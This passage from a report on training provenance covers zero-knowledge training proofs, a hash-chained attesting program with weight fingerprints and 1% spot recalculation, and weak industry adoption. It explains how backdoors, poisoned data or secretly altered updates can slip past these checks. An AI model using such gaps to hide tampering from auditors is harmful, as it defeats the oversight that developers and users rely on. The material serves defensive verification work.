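These proofs do not show that the starting model or the training data is safe. A trainer can fine-tune exactly as promised and produce a valid proof even if the model already contained a backdoor or somebody poisoned the data before the trainer committed to it. Labs may also dislike revealing how they train. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that such proofs keep the data and model private but expose the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

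Another kind of proof shows that a finished checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose. The computation it requires does not grow with the number of training steps. Xia and colleagues list 131 seconds for a test of a 13-billion-weight model on 512 tokens, though the proof covered only some of the model's operations. A backdoored model could pass this test if the auditor's inputs lacked the trigger.

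#### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's attesting program runs beside the training program on the trainer's own machines. For each update, it records a hash of the data, fingerprints of the weights before and after, and hashes of the optimiser state (the running averages that help determine the next adjustment). Each entry depends on the one before it, so deleting or replacing an entry breaks the chain.

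Because hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, the program multiplies each weight matrix *θ* by a fixed, narrower matrix *Q* and hashes the smaller result, *θQ*. The hash can miss a change *Δ* to the weights only if *ΔQ* = 0. Liu and Sharma chose *Q* so that, if it has *ℓ* columns, any such change must alter more than *ℓ* weights in every row it affects.

They also tried to defeat their own fingerprint by training a model with 100 million weights to change its answers while keeping the fingerprint the same. The system detected every altered model they reported.

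The fingerprints reveal changes made between updates, and recalculation detects updates that did not follow the declared procedure. The program recalculates a random 1% of updates, so it would probably miss a single altered one. If an attacker secretly adds data to *k* updates, and each has an independent 1% chance of being selected, the chance of catching the attacker is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 63% for 100 updates and 95% for about 300.

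The overhead is far lower than OPEN-1B's, partly because the program recalculates updates on the original hardware and does not need identical results on every make of chip. However, Liu and Sharma measured the overhead on only two graphics processors. Their system performed best when a run was split between processors, because it could copy data while the processors waited for each other.

An attacker who controls the trainer's machines can study the attesting program. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the trainer cannot imitate, extract or modify the program. Their threat model covers a trainer with full user-level control, but an intruder with administrator rights might be able to do more. Running the program inside a zero-knowledge system would remove the need to hide its code, but they chose scrambling because it is faster.

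### Adoption and legal requirements

SLSA's guidelines cite Google's Binary Authorization for Borg as a case study of a company applying such controls to its own software. This shows that a very large company can enforce them on production code, but not that Google or any other leading lab attests its training runs. Vandendriessche and colleagues found no built-in provenance tracking in Google Colab, Amazon's SageMaker or Kaggle Notebooks, which smaller developers use. Outsiders therefore have to rely on what the developer tells them.

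Vandendriessche and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act now requires strict documentation of AI systems, and they present AIBoMGen as a way to help developers comply. Documentation can be much weaker evidence than attestation. Developers usually describe their models on Hugging Face in model cards, which they write by hand, and a reader cannot verify from the card alone that it is accurate or complete. An inspector with a signed record could at least compare its hashes with the stored data and code.

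SLSA is a voluntary industry standard, though a customer can require it in a contract or ask for certification by an outside auditor. CycloneDX and SPDX, another bill-of-materials format, both have fields for AI models, but few developers use them. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which only about half of respondents were familiar with bills of materials even for ordinary software.

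Labs also have reasons to keep such records private. Cesarano and Monperrus note that data licences may forbid disclosure, training methods may be trade secrets, and publishing details could expose a lab to legal claims. They suggest attestations that reveal only the facts a user needs, and expect that regulators or customers will have to require some disclosures.
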